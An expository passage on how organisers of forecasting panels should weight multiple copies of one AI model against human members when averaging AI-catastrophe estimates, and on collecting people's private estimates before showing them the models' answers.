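Organisers who add AI members to a human panel must decide how many opinions to count them as. Suppose five people put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% and ten copies of one model put it at 20%. The average is 14% if all 15 count equally, but 5% if the copies count as one member. Shao's results suggest that 5% better reflects what the panel has learned.

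The people may also be influenced by the AI members. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports that in mixed groups that had to settle on shared expressions, people initially adopted their partners' expressions more readily than the agents did. That task is very different from estimating risk, but the result is a reason to collect people's private estimates before showing them a model's. An organiser can also run the AI members again without discussion, which provides the kind of comparison group that the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament lacked, though only for the AI members.
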